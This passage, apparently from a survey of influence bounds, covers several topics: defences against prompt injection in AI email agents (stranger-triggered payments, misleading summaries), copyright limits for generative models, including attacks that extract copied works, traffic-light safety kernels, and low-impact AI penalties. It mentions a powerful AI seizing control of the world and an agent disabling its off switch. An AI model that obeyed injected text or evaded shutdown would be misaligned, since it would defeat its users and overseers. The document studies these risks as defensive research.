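Dongol also proves that if the reference agent reveals at most a certain piece of information, such as the calendar, then a relatively secure agent reveals no more than that. An engineer can therefore check what the plan reveals without considering prompt injection.

Relative security doesn't measure how much less useful the fence makes an agent. An agent can't reply to an email it has read if the fence has withdrawn the tool for sending mail. The reference agent has the same monitor and loses the same tool, so comparing the two shows no difference. An agent whose monitor refuses everything also satisfies relative security. Removing a tool can even make a secure agent insecure, if the reference agent needed that tool to reveal something that the real agent still reveals in another way.

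Dongol's framework covers only leaks, so it doesn't cover an injection that makes an agent act without revealing any information. Preventing unwanted payments, for example, requires a policy on actions.

### Payments and misleading summaries

The requirement that a stranger cannot trigger a payment does reduce to an influence bound. Write pay(r, u) for the payments an agent makes when the user's request is r and the untrusted text is u. The bound requires that for any two texts u and u′

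pay(r, u) = pay(r, u′)

unless one of the runs stops early, in which case some payments may be missing. A system can enforce this by requiring that the decision to pay, the payee and the amount all come from trusted data. The labels must be right, and the agent must have no other way to reach the bank. Given that, nobody needs to know who writes the emails or how persuasive they are.

The bound is relative, so it doesn't guarantee that the payments are correct. As Costa and colleagues note, language models misread requests even when all the data are trusted, and an agent that nobody has steered can still do harm.

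No such bound can ensure that a summary doesn't mislead the user. The summary has to depend on the email, so if the email falsely claims that a meeting has moved to Thursday, an accurate summary will repeat the claim, even if the agent never obeys strangers. Whether the user is misled depends on when the meeting really is and what she already knows, which aren't properties of the agent. The quarantined model can also distort the summary. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that an email could cause FIDES to produce an empty one. Requiring trusted text in every message could prevent this, but then the agent could not send summaries of untrusted emails.

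A misleading summary can also lead to a payment. If the user believes a false claim in it and asks the agent to pay, the system treats her request as trusted and the payment goes through. Santos-Grueiro recognises that text an agent copies can influence people, and his system treats that text as untrusted if it comes back as input. But when the user types a request in her own words, the system has no record that an email prompted it. The bound on payments compares runs with the same request r, so it doesn't cover a stranger's influence on what the user asks for.

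## Copyright and a work's influence on a generative model

A generative model is a program that produces text, images or music, and everything it produces depends on the works in its training data. It therefore cannot ignore those works in the way that an agent can ignore a stranger's email when choosing whom to pay. Copyright law permits much of this influence, and the requirement is only that the model's outputs do not unlawfully copy any of the works. Users cannot easily check this, because the model keeps no record of which works an output came from.

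### Why access matters in copyright law

In the United States, a copyright owner who sues over copying has to show that the defendant had access to her work and that the defendant's work is substantially similar to the original parts of hers. Similarity alone is not enough. In 1991 the Supreme Court gave the example of two poets who know nothing of each other but write identical poems, and each can hold a copyright in his own. A federal appeals court had already written in 1970 that copying must have caused the similarity.

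Infringement therefore looks like a good candidate for an influence bound. The natural baseline is a model that had no access to the work. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) bases a definition on this comparison. The definition covers only the finished model's output, not whether the company was allowed to train on the works.

### Near access-freeness

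For each copyrighted work C in the training data, choose a "safe" model, safe_C, whose training gave it no access to C. Write p(y | x) for the probability that the real model responds to prompt x with output y. The real model is k-near access-free if, for every prompt x, every output y and every such work C,

p(y | x) ≤ 2^k × safe_C(y | x)

The number k is measured in bits. At k = 0, the real model must behave exactly like the safe one. Each extra bit doubles the limit on how many times likelier an output can be under the real model than under the safe one.

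Because the limit holds for each output, it also holds for the sum over all outputs that are substantially similar to C:

chance that the real model copies C ≤ 2^k × chance that safe_C copies C

Suppose the safe model has a one-in-a-trillion chance of producing something like a certain poem by accident. With k = 10, the real model's chance is at most 1,024 times that, or about one in a billion.

The guarantee is relative to the safe model, so it keeps the chance of copying low only if the safe model is itself very unlikely to copy. The safe model is usually very unlikely to reproduce a long passage. But if the user pastes a poem into the prompt and tells the model to repeat it, the safe model would repeat it too. Vyas and colleagues consider this result reasonable, because nobody blames a word processor when somebody pastes a poem into it.

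### Combining two models trained on different halves

Training a separate safe model for every copyrighted work would be hopelessly expensive. Vyas and colleagues need only two:

1. Split the training data into two halves, so that each copyrighted work is in only one of them.
2. Train one model on each half. Whichever work you pick, one of the two models never had access to it.
3. For each possible output, take the smaller of the two models' probabilities.
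4. These smaller numbers add up to less than 100%, so divide each of them by their total.

Suppose the model can output only four poems. Poem A is in the first half of the data, poem B is in the second half, and the other two are new.

| Output | Model 1 (trained on A) | Model 2 (trained on B) | Smaller | Combined model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poem A | 20% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.14% |
| Poem B | 0.1% | 20% | 0.1% | 0.14% |
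| New poem 1 | 50% | 40% | 40% | 57.1% |
| New poem 2 | 29.9% | 39.9% | 29.9% | 42.7% |

Each original model copies a poem from its half of the data a fifth of the time, but the combined model almost never does. The smaller probabilities add up to 70.1%, and dividing by 0.701 multiplies each of them by about 1.43. The combined model is therefore at most about 1.43 times as likely as either original model to produce any given output, so k is about 0.5. The more the two models agree, the closer the total is to 100% and the smaller k becomes. If a work can appear in up to m items of the data, the same method works with m + 1 parts, because at least one part will not contain that work.

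A variant starts with a model trained on all the data. It draws an output from this full model, rejects it if it is more than 2^k times as likely under the full model as under at least one of the half-models, and then draws another. Vyas and colleagues tested this on a standard set of small photographs, to which they added many copies of two extra images. The full model reproduced both images. With k = 500, the filter rejected about 3.5% of outputs, and none of the 2,000 images that passed was a copy.

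Even a limit as loose as a factor of 2^500 would leave the chance of an exact copy negligible, because by their estimate a model without access to a given image would produce it exactly with a probability of only about 2^−7680. This estimate covers only exact copies, but a court can find infringement in a looser resemblance.

### Comparison with differential privacy

Near access-freeness resembles differential privacy, which limits how much one person's record can change the probability of any published result. If each record is a single work and the published result is a trained model, differential privacy limits the work's effect on the entire model, including its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), while near access-freeness limits only the effect on outputs. Vyas and colleagues point out that a model could store its whole training set in its weights and still meet their definition,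 as long as it never outputs the stored works.

Their definition is also one-sided. It allows a work to make an output much less likely, because nobody infringes a copyright by failing to produce something. Copyright can tolerate a larger k than privacy can, because it does not protect a few words, whereas a single bit may reveal a medical diagnosis.

These differences make near access-freeness much easier to achieve. Unlike differentially private statistics, the combined model needs no added noise, because a generative model already samples its outputs at random and the definition compares the probabilities of those outputs.

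### Whether copyright can be reduced to privacy

In *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?*, Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues (2024) object to the whole approach, arguing that limits of this kind are both too strict and too lenient.

They are too strict because copyright law lets later authors take a great deal from earlier works. Anyone may use a work whose copyright has expired, and copyright does not protect facts, ideas or methods. For example, a court allowed the broadcaster CBS to draw heavily on an author's theories about the death of the gangster John Dillinger because the court treated those theories as facts. Authors may even take protected expression if the use is fair. The Supreme Court sided with the rap group 2 Live Crew, which had copied parts of "Oh, Pretty Woman" for a parody.

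The combined model can lose facts. For example, suppose only one book in the training data mentions a mill fire, and it gives the year as 1887. When a user asks for the year, the model trained on that book outputs "1887" 90% of the time. The other model, which was not trained on the book, gives each of 100 years the same probability. The combined model outputs "1887" only about 9% of the time.

The variant with a filter could avoid this. With k = 7, it accepts any output that is at most 128 times as likely under the model as under the other model, and "1887" is only 90 times as likely. A copy of a long poem would far exceed the limit. But a parody may take as much from a song as an unlawful copy does, and no value of k would let the filter accept the parody and reject the copy. This is because k limits how much an output owes to a work, while lawfulness also depends on what the output takes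 and for what purpose.

Elkin-Koren and colleagues considered whether a better choice of safe model would help. The safe model for a song could be trained on the song but use only what the law allows. However, the real model has to stay close to every safe model at once. If the safe model for an unrelated painting has learned nothing from the song, it is very unlikely to produce a parody of the song. The definition therefore suppresses the parody, even though the parody does not resemble the painting.

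The limits are too lenient when the same expression appears in several works. Lynn Goldsmith photographed the singer Prince, and Andy Warhol made 16 pictures from the photograph. If a company trains a model on Warhol's pictures but not on the photograph, an output could still copy Goldsmith's expression and infringe her copyright. If the photograph is in the data too, removing it makes little difference, because a model trained on the remaining pictures may produce the same output. Vyas and colleagues recognised this problem and suggested removing similar works together, for example by grouping them by author.

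In *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, Cohen (2026) agrees that copyright does not reduce to privacy but calls the claim a straw man. He wants a condition sufficient to prevent infringing outputs, even if it also prevents some lawful ones. If a condition is too strict, somebody can improve it later, but one that is too lenient fails at its purpose.

He also accepts a legal objection from Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann. Someone who copies a work cannot defend himself by showing that he would otherwise have copied the same thing from elsewhere. The real model did have access to the work, so once it has produced a copy, its closeness to a model without access is no defence. The definition can help only by making copies rare.

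### Copying a poem one character at a time

Cohen proved that limiting a work's influence on a model does not always make copies of the work rare. Suppose the training data contain a poem of 1,000 characters. The safe model responds to every prompt with one character chosen at random from 256, so it has clearly copied nothing. A second model responds to the prompt "1" with the poem's first character, to "2" with the second, and so on.

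The safe model produces the right character with probability 1/256, and the new model produces it with certainty. The ratio is 256, or 2^8, so the new model is near access-free with k = 8. Yet a user who types the numbers from 1 to 1,000 gets the whole poem without knowing anything about it beforehand.

Each output contains at most one character, and the definition covers only single outputs. Across 1,000 prompts, the factors multiply to 2^8000, exactly enough to cancel the 2^−8000 chance of typing the poem at random.

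Cohen's theorem covers every k above zero, and a smaller k only means that the user has to ask more times. With k = 0.1, a model can still give each binary digit of the poem correctly 53.6% of the time instead of 50%. If the user asks for the same digit 5,000 times and takes the majority answer, the chance that it is wrong is less than one in a million.

He also found that the method can fail on a single prompt. Suppose each half-model contains a lookup table that returns a stored work whenever a prompt describes its ideas. Anyone is free to use ideas, so the user does nothing wrong by describing them. The half-model that has the poem assigns it a probability of 1 and everything else 0. The other half-model assigns the poem a tiny probability, such as 2^−8000. The smaller of the two probabilities is then zero for every output except the poem, so the poem's probability rises to 1 when the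 method divides by the total.

This is consistent with the theorem about the combined model, because the theorem allows k to vary from prompt to prompt. On this prompt k is 8,000, so the theorem allows a chance of copying as high as 100%.

Cohen calls a training method "tainted" if a fixed user, who knows only a work's unprotected ideas, can reliably get copies from the resulting model whatever the training data are. His examples are contrived, and he accepts that near access-freeness may give useful protection in practice. But he cites an attack on image models by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi, in which repeatedly prompting a model with a picture's original caption and keeping the closest result raised the rate of copying from 0.40% to 13.64%. The method they attacked differed somewhat from the original method, so Cohen treats the result as strong evidence rather than proof.

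### Comparing the user with the same user in a clean room

Cohen's replacement covers everything the user does. He borrowed the idea from companies that reverse-engineer a product in a "clean room". They give a team the product's specifications but never the product itself, so any resemblance between the team's version and the original is a coincidence.

For a copyrighted work c, the clean room is a world in which the company trained the model on its data with c and everything derived from it removed. The user follows the same rule in both worlds. She can send as many prompts as she likes, react to the answers, edit them and draw on anything else she knows. Only the work she finally produces counts.

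A user is β-blameless if, for every work c, the chance that her final work resembles c is at most β when she works in the clean room for c. The same limit applies to copyrighted works that the training data give no access to. A training method is (κ, β)-clean if every β-blameless user has at most a κ chance of copying any copyrighted work when she uses the real model.

The model that recites a poem character by character fails this test. A user who types the numbers from 1 to 1,000 is blameless because she would get no poem in the clean room, but the real model gives her a copy. A user who types in the poem herself would copy it even in the clean room, so the definition doesn't protect her.

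Cohen proved that differentially private training is clean if the dataset is "golden", meaning that at most one item comes from each copyrighted work. The dataset could include Goldsmith's photograph or one of Warhol's pictures of Prince, but not both. Removing a work then removes at most one item, so the probability of any trained model changes by a factor of at most e^ε. Prompting the model is post-processing, so the same factor applies to the user's final work, however many prompts she sends. Near access-freeness does not guarantee this because it limits each output separately.

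Adding up the risk over the N copyrighted works that the data give access to, Cohen obtained

κ = (e^ε × N + 1) × β

plus a small term for the relaxed form of differential privacy that is common in practice. With ε = 1 and 20,000 works, a user with a β of one in a million has at most a 5.4% chance of copying something. If her β is one in a billion, the limit is about 1 in 18,000. Cohen guesses that a conscientious user could achieve a β in this range. With 200 million works, however, even the one-in-a-billion user's limit would be above 50%. He expects the true risk to be far lower, since a realistic picture of a bird will never resemble the Cat in the Hat.

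The theorem relies on more facts about the world than noninterference does. Whether a dataset is golden depends on who borrowed from whom, which nobody can determine from the files. Cohen thinks experts could check tens of thousands of items, enough to adapt an existing model, but that checking the data used to train a large model from scratch is hopeless. Nobody, including the user, can check whether a user is blameless. Cohen believes people can avoid copying works they know well, but admits he has no good explanation of why.

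He therefore suggests a simpler rule for dividing the cost when copying occurs. The model's provider would pay if the copied work appeared too often in the training data, which experts could determine by examining it.

### What else makes copying unlawful

An influence bound deals with one element of infringement, which is whether an output resembles a work because the work was in the training data. Courts have also had to decide whether the model itself is an unlawful copy, even before it produces any output.

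Courts disagree about whether a generative model contains copies of the works it was trained on. According to Lemley and Cooper's *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), a Munich court ruled in November 2025 that ChatGPT contained copies of song lyrics. An English court ruled that the image generator Stable Diffusion did not contain copies of the photographs in its training data. US courts had not decided the question. In July 2026 the Munich court ruled against the music generator Suno in a case about six songs. According to The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the court found separate infringements in the training, the model's memorisation of the songs, the offering of the model to the public and the outputs.

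On the Munich court's view, a model that stores its training set would infringe no matter how well a filter controlled its outputs. Lemley and Cooper expect US courts to find a copy in a model only if somebody can extract the work easily. A filter might help in that case, unless the company publishes the weights, because anyone could then run the model without the filter.

Adi Haviv and the four critics of the privacy approach argue in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues, 2026) that courts and engineers should concentrate on outputs. They compare a model to an encrypted file of a book that nobody has the key to. The file contains all the information in the book but arguably isn't a copy of it. They add that researchers extracted passages of *The Great Gatsby* from a model by giving it other passages of the novel. Like Cohen, they therefore consider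 what the user contributed.

Fair use also raises questions about markets and how a company obtained the works. A trial court in Delaware rejected a fair-use defence by Ross, a legal-research startup, mainly because Ross was building a substitute for the service whose material it had copied. The appeals court also ruled against Ross, but stressed that the case did not involve generative AI, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

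In October 2026, supporters of both sides were arguing about fair use in the copyright litigation against OpenAI in New York. Sag (2026) argued in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* that the court should judge the use by the model's outputs under realistic conditions. The Copyright Alliance (2026) argued in its brief that knowingly using pirated works should weigh heavily against fair use. Suppose two companies train identical models on the same novel, but one bought its copy and the other took it from a pirate site. The novel influences both models equally, but under the Copyright Alliance's argument the second company has a much weaker defence.

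## What a traffic-light controller can guarantee about safety

An influence bound helps with copyright because copying depends on where an output came from, but physical safety usually depends on the output itself. If two crossing roads get a green light at once, cars may collide no matter what caused the signals. Engineers can still borrow from computer security the idea of a small trusted kernel, whose guarantee holds however badly the rest of the software behaves.

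In 1986, at a symposium in Glasgow, the computer scientist who had proposed the separation kernel asked whether a kernel could guarantee safety as well as secrecy. Rushby (1989), in *Kernels for Safety?*, concluded that it can rule out certain "faults of commission", in which a system does something it should not. The formal claim is

for every σ in op\*, P(σ)

Here op is the set of all operations that software on the machine can carry out, inside or outside the kernel, and op\* is the set of all sequences of those operations. P(σ) means that the safety rule P holds after the sequence σ. The claim covers every sequence, including those caused by a bug or an attack.

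Rushby (1993) explained in *Critical System Properties* that a kernel controls the software above it only by not providing certain facilities. If programs can fire a weapon only through the kernel, and the kernel provides no way to fire before aiming, then no program can fire before aiming. But the kernel can't make a program aim well or fire when it should. Kernels do not prevent faults of omission, in which a program fails to do what is required.

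### A kernel for traffic lights

Ammann tried the idea on traffic lights, using the rules in an American industry standard. Traffic-light controllers respond to road sensors, network messages, a front panel and approaching emergency vehicles, and their source code can exceed 10 megabytes. In Ammann's design, all this software can change a light only by calling a small kernel.

The kernel has a table of the traffic directions that conflict, such as two roads that cross. Its main rule is

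for every conflicting pair d₁, d₂: light(d₁) = red or light(d₂) = red

There are also three rules about time:

- A yellow light stays yellow for at least a set time, from 3 to 25.5 seconds depending on the direction.
- A red light stays red until every conflicting light has been red for its "clearance" time, from 0 to 25.5 seconds, so that cars already in the junction can leave.
- After an error, the lights flash for at least a set period of 6 to 16 seconds. The other rules don't apply during this flashing.

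Suppose east–west traffic has a green light, the yellow time is 4 seconds and the clearance time is 2 seconds. When the rest of the software requests yellow, the kernel changes the east–west light at once. If the software requests red after 3 seconds, the kernel rejects the request, but after 4 seconds it changes the light to red. The north–south light can turn green 2 seconds after that.

Ammann showed that the rules hold after every sequence of operations by checking each operation individually. For example, only two operations can change a red light. One turns it green and the other starts a planned flashing mode, and both first check the clearance times. The clearance rule therefore holds however long the sequence is, and nobody has to read the rest of the source code to verify this. The analysis also showed that the table needs another condition, that no direction may conflict with itself.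 If one did, its light could never turn green.

Ammann also considered a short controller program that Nancy Leveson and two colleagues had published. When cars arrived in a certain order, the program switched the north–south light directly from green to red. Leveson and her colleagues found this fault by reasoning backwards from a dangerous outcome, a method that may miss other faults. If the program had to call Ammann's kernel to change the lights, the kernel would catch every violation of its rules as the program ran.

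The standard sets a minimum time for green lights too, but Ammann left it out of the kernel. Cutting a green light short is not a safety failure, and the controller sometimes has to do it to let an emergency vehicle through.

### Why the kernel cannot guarantee that cars won't collide

Ammann gives two conditions for a kernel to guarantee a safety rule: the rule mentions only things the kernel controls, and nothing outside the kernel can make it false. The main rule meets both conditions if "light" means the colour the kernel has stored for each direction, because no other software can change that colour.

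The kernel doesn't meet the safety requirements if "light" means the lamp above the road, because a short circuit can turn on a green lamp even when the kernel has set that direction to red. Traffic lights therefore also need their existing separate hardware monitor, which checks the signals and makes the lights flash if two of them conflict, whatever the cause.

However, the monitor doesn't have each junction's settings. It requires a total of only 2.6 seconds for yellow and clearance, because a higher minimum would delay traffic at junctions that don't need it. At the junction with 4 seconds of yellow and 2 of clearance, the crossing traffic should wait 6 seconds. If a fault reduces this to 5 seconds, the monitor accepts it, but a kernel with the junction's own settings does not.

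Those settings come from a traffic engineer, and the kernel can't check whether they are right. If she leaves a conflicting pair of lights out of the table, the kernel can turn both green without breaking any of its rules.

The requirement that no cars collide fails the first condition because the kernel controls only the lights. Whether the lights prevent a collision depends on drivers, brakes and the road surface.

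A car approaching the junction at 50 km/h travels 13.9 metres per second. If the driver needs 1 second to react and then brakes at 3 metres per second squared, she stops in 46 metres. If she keeps going, she covers 56 metres during the 4 seconds of yellow. So wherever she is when the light turns yellow, she can either stop in time or reach the junction before the light turns red.

On an icy road, where the driver can brake only half as hard, she needs 78 metres to stop. If she is 70 metres away when the light turns yellow, she can't stop in time, and if she keeps going, she enters the junction about a second after her light turns red. The crossing traffic gets a green light less than a second later, without the kernel having broken any of its rules.

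In Jackson's terms, inferring what the cars will do from what the lights do requires many domain assumptions. The rule about conflicting lights is therefore a useful specification, but not a substitute for the requirement that cars avoid collisions.

### A rule about outputs

The rule about conflicting lights forbids certain combinations of outputs, whatever caused them. It is not an influence bound either, because a sensor in the road, an ambulance, or a hacker who has taken over all the software outside the kernel can still determine which road gets a green light and when, within the timing rules.

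A controller that ignored its inputs and followed a fixed timetable would satisfy an influence bound of zero, even if the timetable turned every light green at noon.

Unlike noninterference, Ammann's rules apply to each run separately, so the kernel can enforce them by checking each command as it arrives. But they do less to protect against what the environment does with the outputs, such as a driver ignoring a red light.

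### When refusing a command is safe

Ammann's kernel works by refusing commands, which helps only when refusing them is safe. A hacker could keep every light red indefinitely without breaking any of the kernel's rules. Ammann notes that interrupting service is itself a safety concern.

Engineers can sometimes arrange for an omission to have a safe result. Rushby describes an example of Leveson's, a program that compares measurements from a nuclear reactor with their limits. It marks dangerous measurements as "tripped", and certain combinations of tripped measurements shut the reactor down. If the program starts with every measurement marked as normal and stalls partway through, it may never mark the dangerous ones. If it starts with every measurement tripped and clears the normal ones, a stall may cause an unnecessary shutdown but won't prevent a necessary one. This works because a reactor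 can shut down safely, whereas an aircraft in flight has no safe alternative to working flight controls.

In *Generalized Implementation of Software Safety Policies*, Knight and Wika examined how much a safety kernel could do for two systems more complicated than a traffic-light controller. One was an experimental brain surgery device that used electromagnets to steer a small magnet through the brain. The other was a research reactor at the University of Virginia. They identified 42 safety rules for the surgical device and an initial 43 for the reactor.

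Some of the rules concern only commands. For example, an X-ray source must be off for 0.2 seconds before the software turns it on again. Others also depend on sensors, such as the rule that the current in the electromagnets must drop to zero if the small magnet moves faster than 2 millimetres per second. A kernel can make sure that the software sends the command to cut the current to zero when the measured speed is too high, but it can't make sure that the measurement is correct.

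One of the reactor rules requires the reactor to respond when an operator adjusts the controls. This rule constrains the reactor itself, so software can check whether it holds but can't guarantee it.

Knight and Wika sorted the rules into twelve categories and planned a prototype kernel that would enforce the six most closely related to operating the devices. They judged that enforcing the rest there would bring less benefit and make the kernel more expensive, slower and harder to check.

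### Fault containment in aircraft and cars

One kind of safety requirement reduces to a limit on influence. Airliners traditionally had a separate computer for each function, such as the autopilot or the autothrottle (which controls engine thrust), so a fault in one computer had few ways to affect the others. Newer designs save weight, power and money by running several functions on a shared computer, where a fault can spread more easily. The Phobos 1 spacecraft was lost after keyboard data overflowed into memory that belonged to a critical flight-control function.

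*Partitioning in Avionics Architectures* (Rushby, 1999) therefore proposed that the software in one partition of a shared computer must not affect the behaviour or performance of the software in another. For functions that don't need to communicate, this limits influence to zero. The requirement resembles the seL4 property, except that it limits the influence of faulty software instead of a secret.

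The bound matters because aircraft certification depends on failures being independent when their combination could be catastrophic. Suppose two functions each fail once in 100,000 flight hours. If the failures are independent, both functions fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. But if one in ten failures of the first function also disables the second, both fail about once in a million hours, which is 10,000 times as often.

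Engineers can also test a function while the other partitions are empty, because it will behave the same way when they are full. They don't need to predict how the other functions might go wrong.

Fault containment and secrecy need slightly different bounds. A flight-control function must get its processor time on schedule, so partitioning has to cover delays, which the seL4 proof leaves out. Fault containment does allow one function to leave old values in the processor's registers, as long as the next function doesn't rely on them, but in a secure system those values would be a leak.

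Most functions have to exchange some data, so Di Vito (1998), in *A Formal Model of Partitioning for Integrated Modular Avionics*, found strict noninterference too strong. He instead required the shared computer to do only what separate computers with the same permitted connections could do. His model covers memory but not timing.

This requirement is relative to a baseline of separate computers. Partitioning doesn't protect the autopilot from a design error in its own software or from a wrong reading that arrives over a permitted connection. It also doesn't protect against processor failure, for which an aircraft needs spare hardware.

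The car industry's safety standard, ISO 26262, has a similar requirement called "freedom from interference". In the 2011 edition, this means that a failure in one component must not make another fail in a way that could violate a safety requirement (quoted in Haworth 2017, *A question about ISO26262*, a post to a system safety mailing list). This is weaker than an influence bound of zero because it allows a faulty radio to disturb the dashboard clock, but not the brakes. Engineers therefore have to know which effects are dangerous before they can check for freedom from interference.

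The standard also defines "independence", which covers failures with a common cause as well, according to the safety consultancy exida. The brakes and their backup would not be independent if a single power cut could disable both, even if neither could disturb the other.

Haworth doubted that the definition of freedom from interference captured its intended meaning, because "failure" means that a component can no longer perform its function. Taken literally, the definition could exclude a component that floods another with messages while still doing its own job. Drew (2017) replied on the list that refusing to fix such a component on those grounds would be a bigger problem than the wording of the standard. An influence bound does not depend on whether the first component counts as having failed, because it compares the second component's behaviour with and without the messages.

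### Safety as a property of the whole system

Leveson and other safety engineers hold that safety is a property of a whole system, not of its components. A component can meet its specification and still cause an accident if the specification is wrong. Rushby cites evidence from Leveson and the sociologist Charles Perrow that most accidents result from poor foresight in design and specification, including wrong assumptions about the equipment that a computer controls.

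Fault containment doesn't address such mistakes. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018) doesn't cover the "nominal performance" of a car's electronics, meaning how well they work when nothing has failed.

Functions can disturb each other even when faults don't spread between them. In older airliners, separate computers ran the autothrottle, which controlled engine thrust, and the autopilot, which controlled the angle of the aircraft's nose. Thrust and nose angle affect each other, but there was little coordination between the two functions, so they interfered through the aircraft itself. Rushby quotes a report that the autothrottle "constantly upsets" the autopilot's control of the flight path, and vice versa. He adds that dividing control in this way helped produce the complicated autopilot modes that confuse pilots. People have blamed this kind of confusion for numerous fatal crashes.

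Leveson starts with the accident and works backwards to a hazard, a condition that could lead to it. An air traffic control system can't prevent every mid-air collision, because some depend on whether the pilots notice each other and react in time. But it can try to keep aircraft a certain distance apart, so the hazard is two aircraft coming closer than that. For the junction, an engineer can work back from a collision to cars crossing each other's path, and from there to two conflicting lights that are both not red. A kernel can enforce a rule against that last condition.

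The kernel partly answers Leveson's argument. It can guarantee the rule even if all the other software is faulty, which is valuable because even simple rules are hard to enforce in complicated software. Ammann cites the Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine that had accidents in which the strength of the beam did not match the position of a turntable, even though the rule that the two must match was simple and well understood.

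Choosing the right rules still requires an analysis of the whole system, which Ammann leaves outside the scope of his paper. That analysis can go out of date even if the kernel still works perfectly. For example, if the city raises the speed limit at the junction from 50 to 70 km/h, a driver on a dry road needs 82 metres to stop but covers only 78 metres during the 4 seconds of yellow. The proof about the kernel is still valid, but the engineer needs to lengthen the yellow light to at least 4.3 seconds.

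## Limiting an agent's effect on the world to avoid harm

Ammann's kernel works because a traffic engineer can list the dangerous combinations of lights in advance. Nobody can write such a list for a household robot, or for an AI agent with access to a company's files, because they could do damage in too many ways. Some researchers have therefore tried to limit how much an agent changes the world. An agent that leaves everything outside its task roughly as it would have been anyway should do little harm, even if its designers forgot to rule out some kinds of damage.

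### Comparing the world with and without the AI

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, were concerned about goals that are harmless for a weak AI but dangerous for a powerful one. For example, a powerful AI could filter someone's spam by shutting down the internet. They proposed that the AI should maximise

U = u − μR

where u measures how well it does its task, R measures its impact on the world, and μ sets how much the impact counts. They put a cap on u, at a level that is fairly easy to reach, but none on R. The AI therefore can't make up for an enormous impact by doing its task spectacularly well.

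To measure impact, they compare the world with one in which the AI never came on. Suppose the signal that starts the AI passes through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. Let X mean that the signal gets through and ¬X that it doesn't. The designers choose millions or billions of varied facts about the world, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. One version of the penalty is then

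R = the largest value of |P(v | X) − P(v | ¬X)|

where v is any combination of values for all those facts. If turning on the AI raises the probability of one combination from 2% to 5%, and changes no other by more, R is 0.03. Nobody has to measure the facts, because the AI estimates R itself.

Comparing probabilities avoids penalizing the AI for effects nobody could have predicted. In one of Armstrong and Levinstein's examples, the AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who votes for Alice instead of Bob partly because he had apricots instead of biscuits. Alice wins by that one vote. The breakfast's impact still counts as low because, as far as anyone could tell beforehand, it hardly changed either candidate's chances.

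Like the bounds on secrets and personal records, the formula limits how much changing one input, the start signal, can alter the probabilities of the result. But here the result is the state of the world instead of a screen or a table, so the AI needs a model of weather, markets and people to estimate R.

The comparison world is also hard to define, because designers who found that their AI hadn't started would probably try again. A sufficiently powerful AI might take control of the world and then set the listed facts to whatever values kept R low. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge this, and intend the penalty to stop the AI before it takes control.

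### Relative reachability

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) presents a penalty that can be tested on simple reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. An agent rewarded for crossing a room quickly will break a vase that stands on the shortest path.

A ban on all irreversible changes would be too strict, since nobody can make an omelette without breaking eggs. Krakovna and colleagues instead subtract a penalty from the reward at each step:

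total reward = r − β × d(s; s′)

Here r is the reward for the task, s is the state of the world after the agent's action, and s′ is the baseline state. d measures how far s deviates from s′, and β sets the weight of the penalty. With a suitable β, the reward for making an omelette outweighs the penalty for breaking eggs, but the reward for saving a second by walking through the vase does not outweigh the penalty for breaking it.

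Their measure of deviation, relative reachability, counts the options that the agent has lost:

d(s; s′) = (1/N) × Σ max(reach(s′, z) − reach(s, z), 0)

The sum runs over all N possible states z of the world. In the simplest version, reach(s, z) is 1 if the agent can get from s to z and 0 if it can't. Each term is therefore 1 if the agent could have reached z from the baseline but no longer can, and 0 otherwise. In another version, reach(s, z) is 0.99 raised to the number of steps needed to get from s to z, so it is about 0.90 for a state ten steps away.

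For example, suppose a robot is alone with a box in an empty room of five squares by five. The robot can push the box but can't pull it. A box against a wall can therefore only slide along that wall, and a box in a corner is stuck for good. The robot can always walk to any free square, so we only need to count the squares where the box could still go. If the box starts in the middle, the penalties before multiplying by β are:

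| Where the robot leaves the box | Squares the box can still occupy | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Away from the walls | 25 | 0 |
| Against a wall | 5 | 20/25 = 0.80 |
| In a corner | 1 | 24/25 = 0.96 |

Suppose a route that leaves the box in a corner is four steps shorter than one that leaves it away from the walls. The robot loses 1 point per step and incurs the penalty once. With β = 10, the penalty for leaving the box in the corner is 9.6 points, so the robot takes the longer route. With β = 3, it is 2.9 points, so the robot takes the shortcut. The right β depends on how much someone minds losing the use of the box.

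An older kind of penalty depends only on whether the agent can return to the baseline state. Pushing a box against a wall and pushing it into a corner both receive the maximum penalty of 1, so a robot that has already pushed the box against a wall has no reason to keep it out of the corner. Similarly, an agent that has broken one vase would receive no further penalty for breaking another 99.

Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a gridworld, a small simulated map of squares, where the shortest path to the goal pushed a box into a corner. Agents with no penalty or the older penalty took that path. Agents with relative reachability took a slightly longer path and pushed the box somewhere they could still retrieve it.

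### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, measured options by how well the agent could still pursue other goals. The designers give it a set of auxiliary goals, each with its own reward. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the total reward the agent could collect for goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. Write ∅ for doing nothing. Then

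penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

scale(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

new reward = R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

where both sums run over the auxiliary goals and R is now the reward for the agent's main task. The penalty adds up how much the action changes the agent's prospects for each goal, compared with doing nothing. Dividing by the scale makes the result independent of the units of reward, and λ sets how cautious the agent is.

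Suppose an agent has three auxiliary goals. If it does nothing, it could still earn 10, 6 and 4 points on them. If it pushes the box into a corner, it could earn 0, 6 and 5. The changes are 10, 0 and 1, for a total of 11, and the scale is 20. With λ = 0.67, the penalty for the push is 0.67 × 11/20, or about 0.37 points.

The third goal adds to the penalty even though the agent's prospects for it improved. This is deliberate, because if an agent is about to be shut down, disabling its off switch improves its prospects for almost every goal, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it. But Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising gains can also hinder changes people want.

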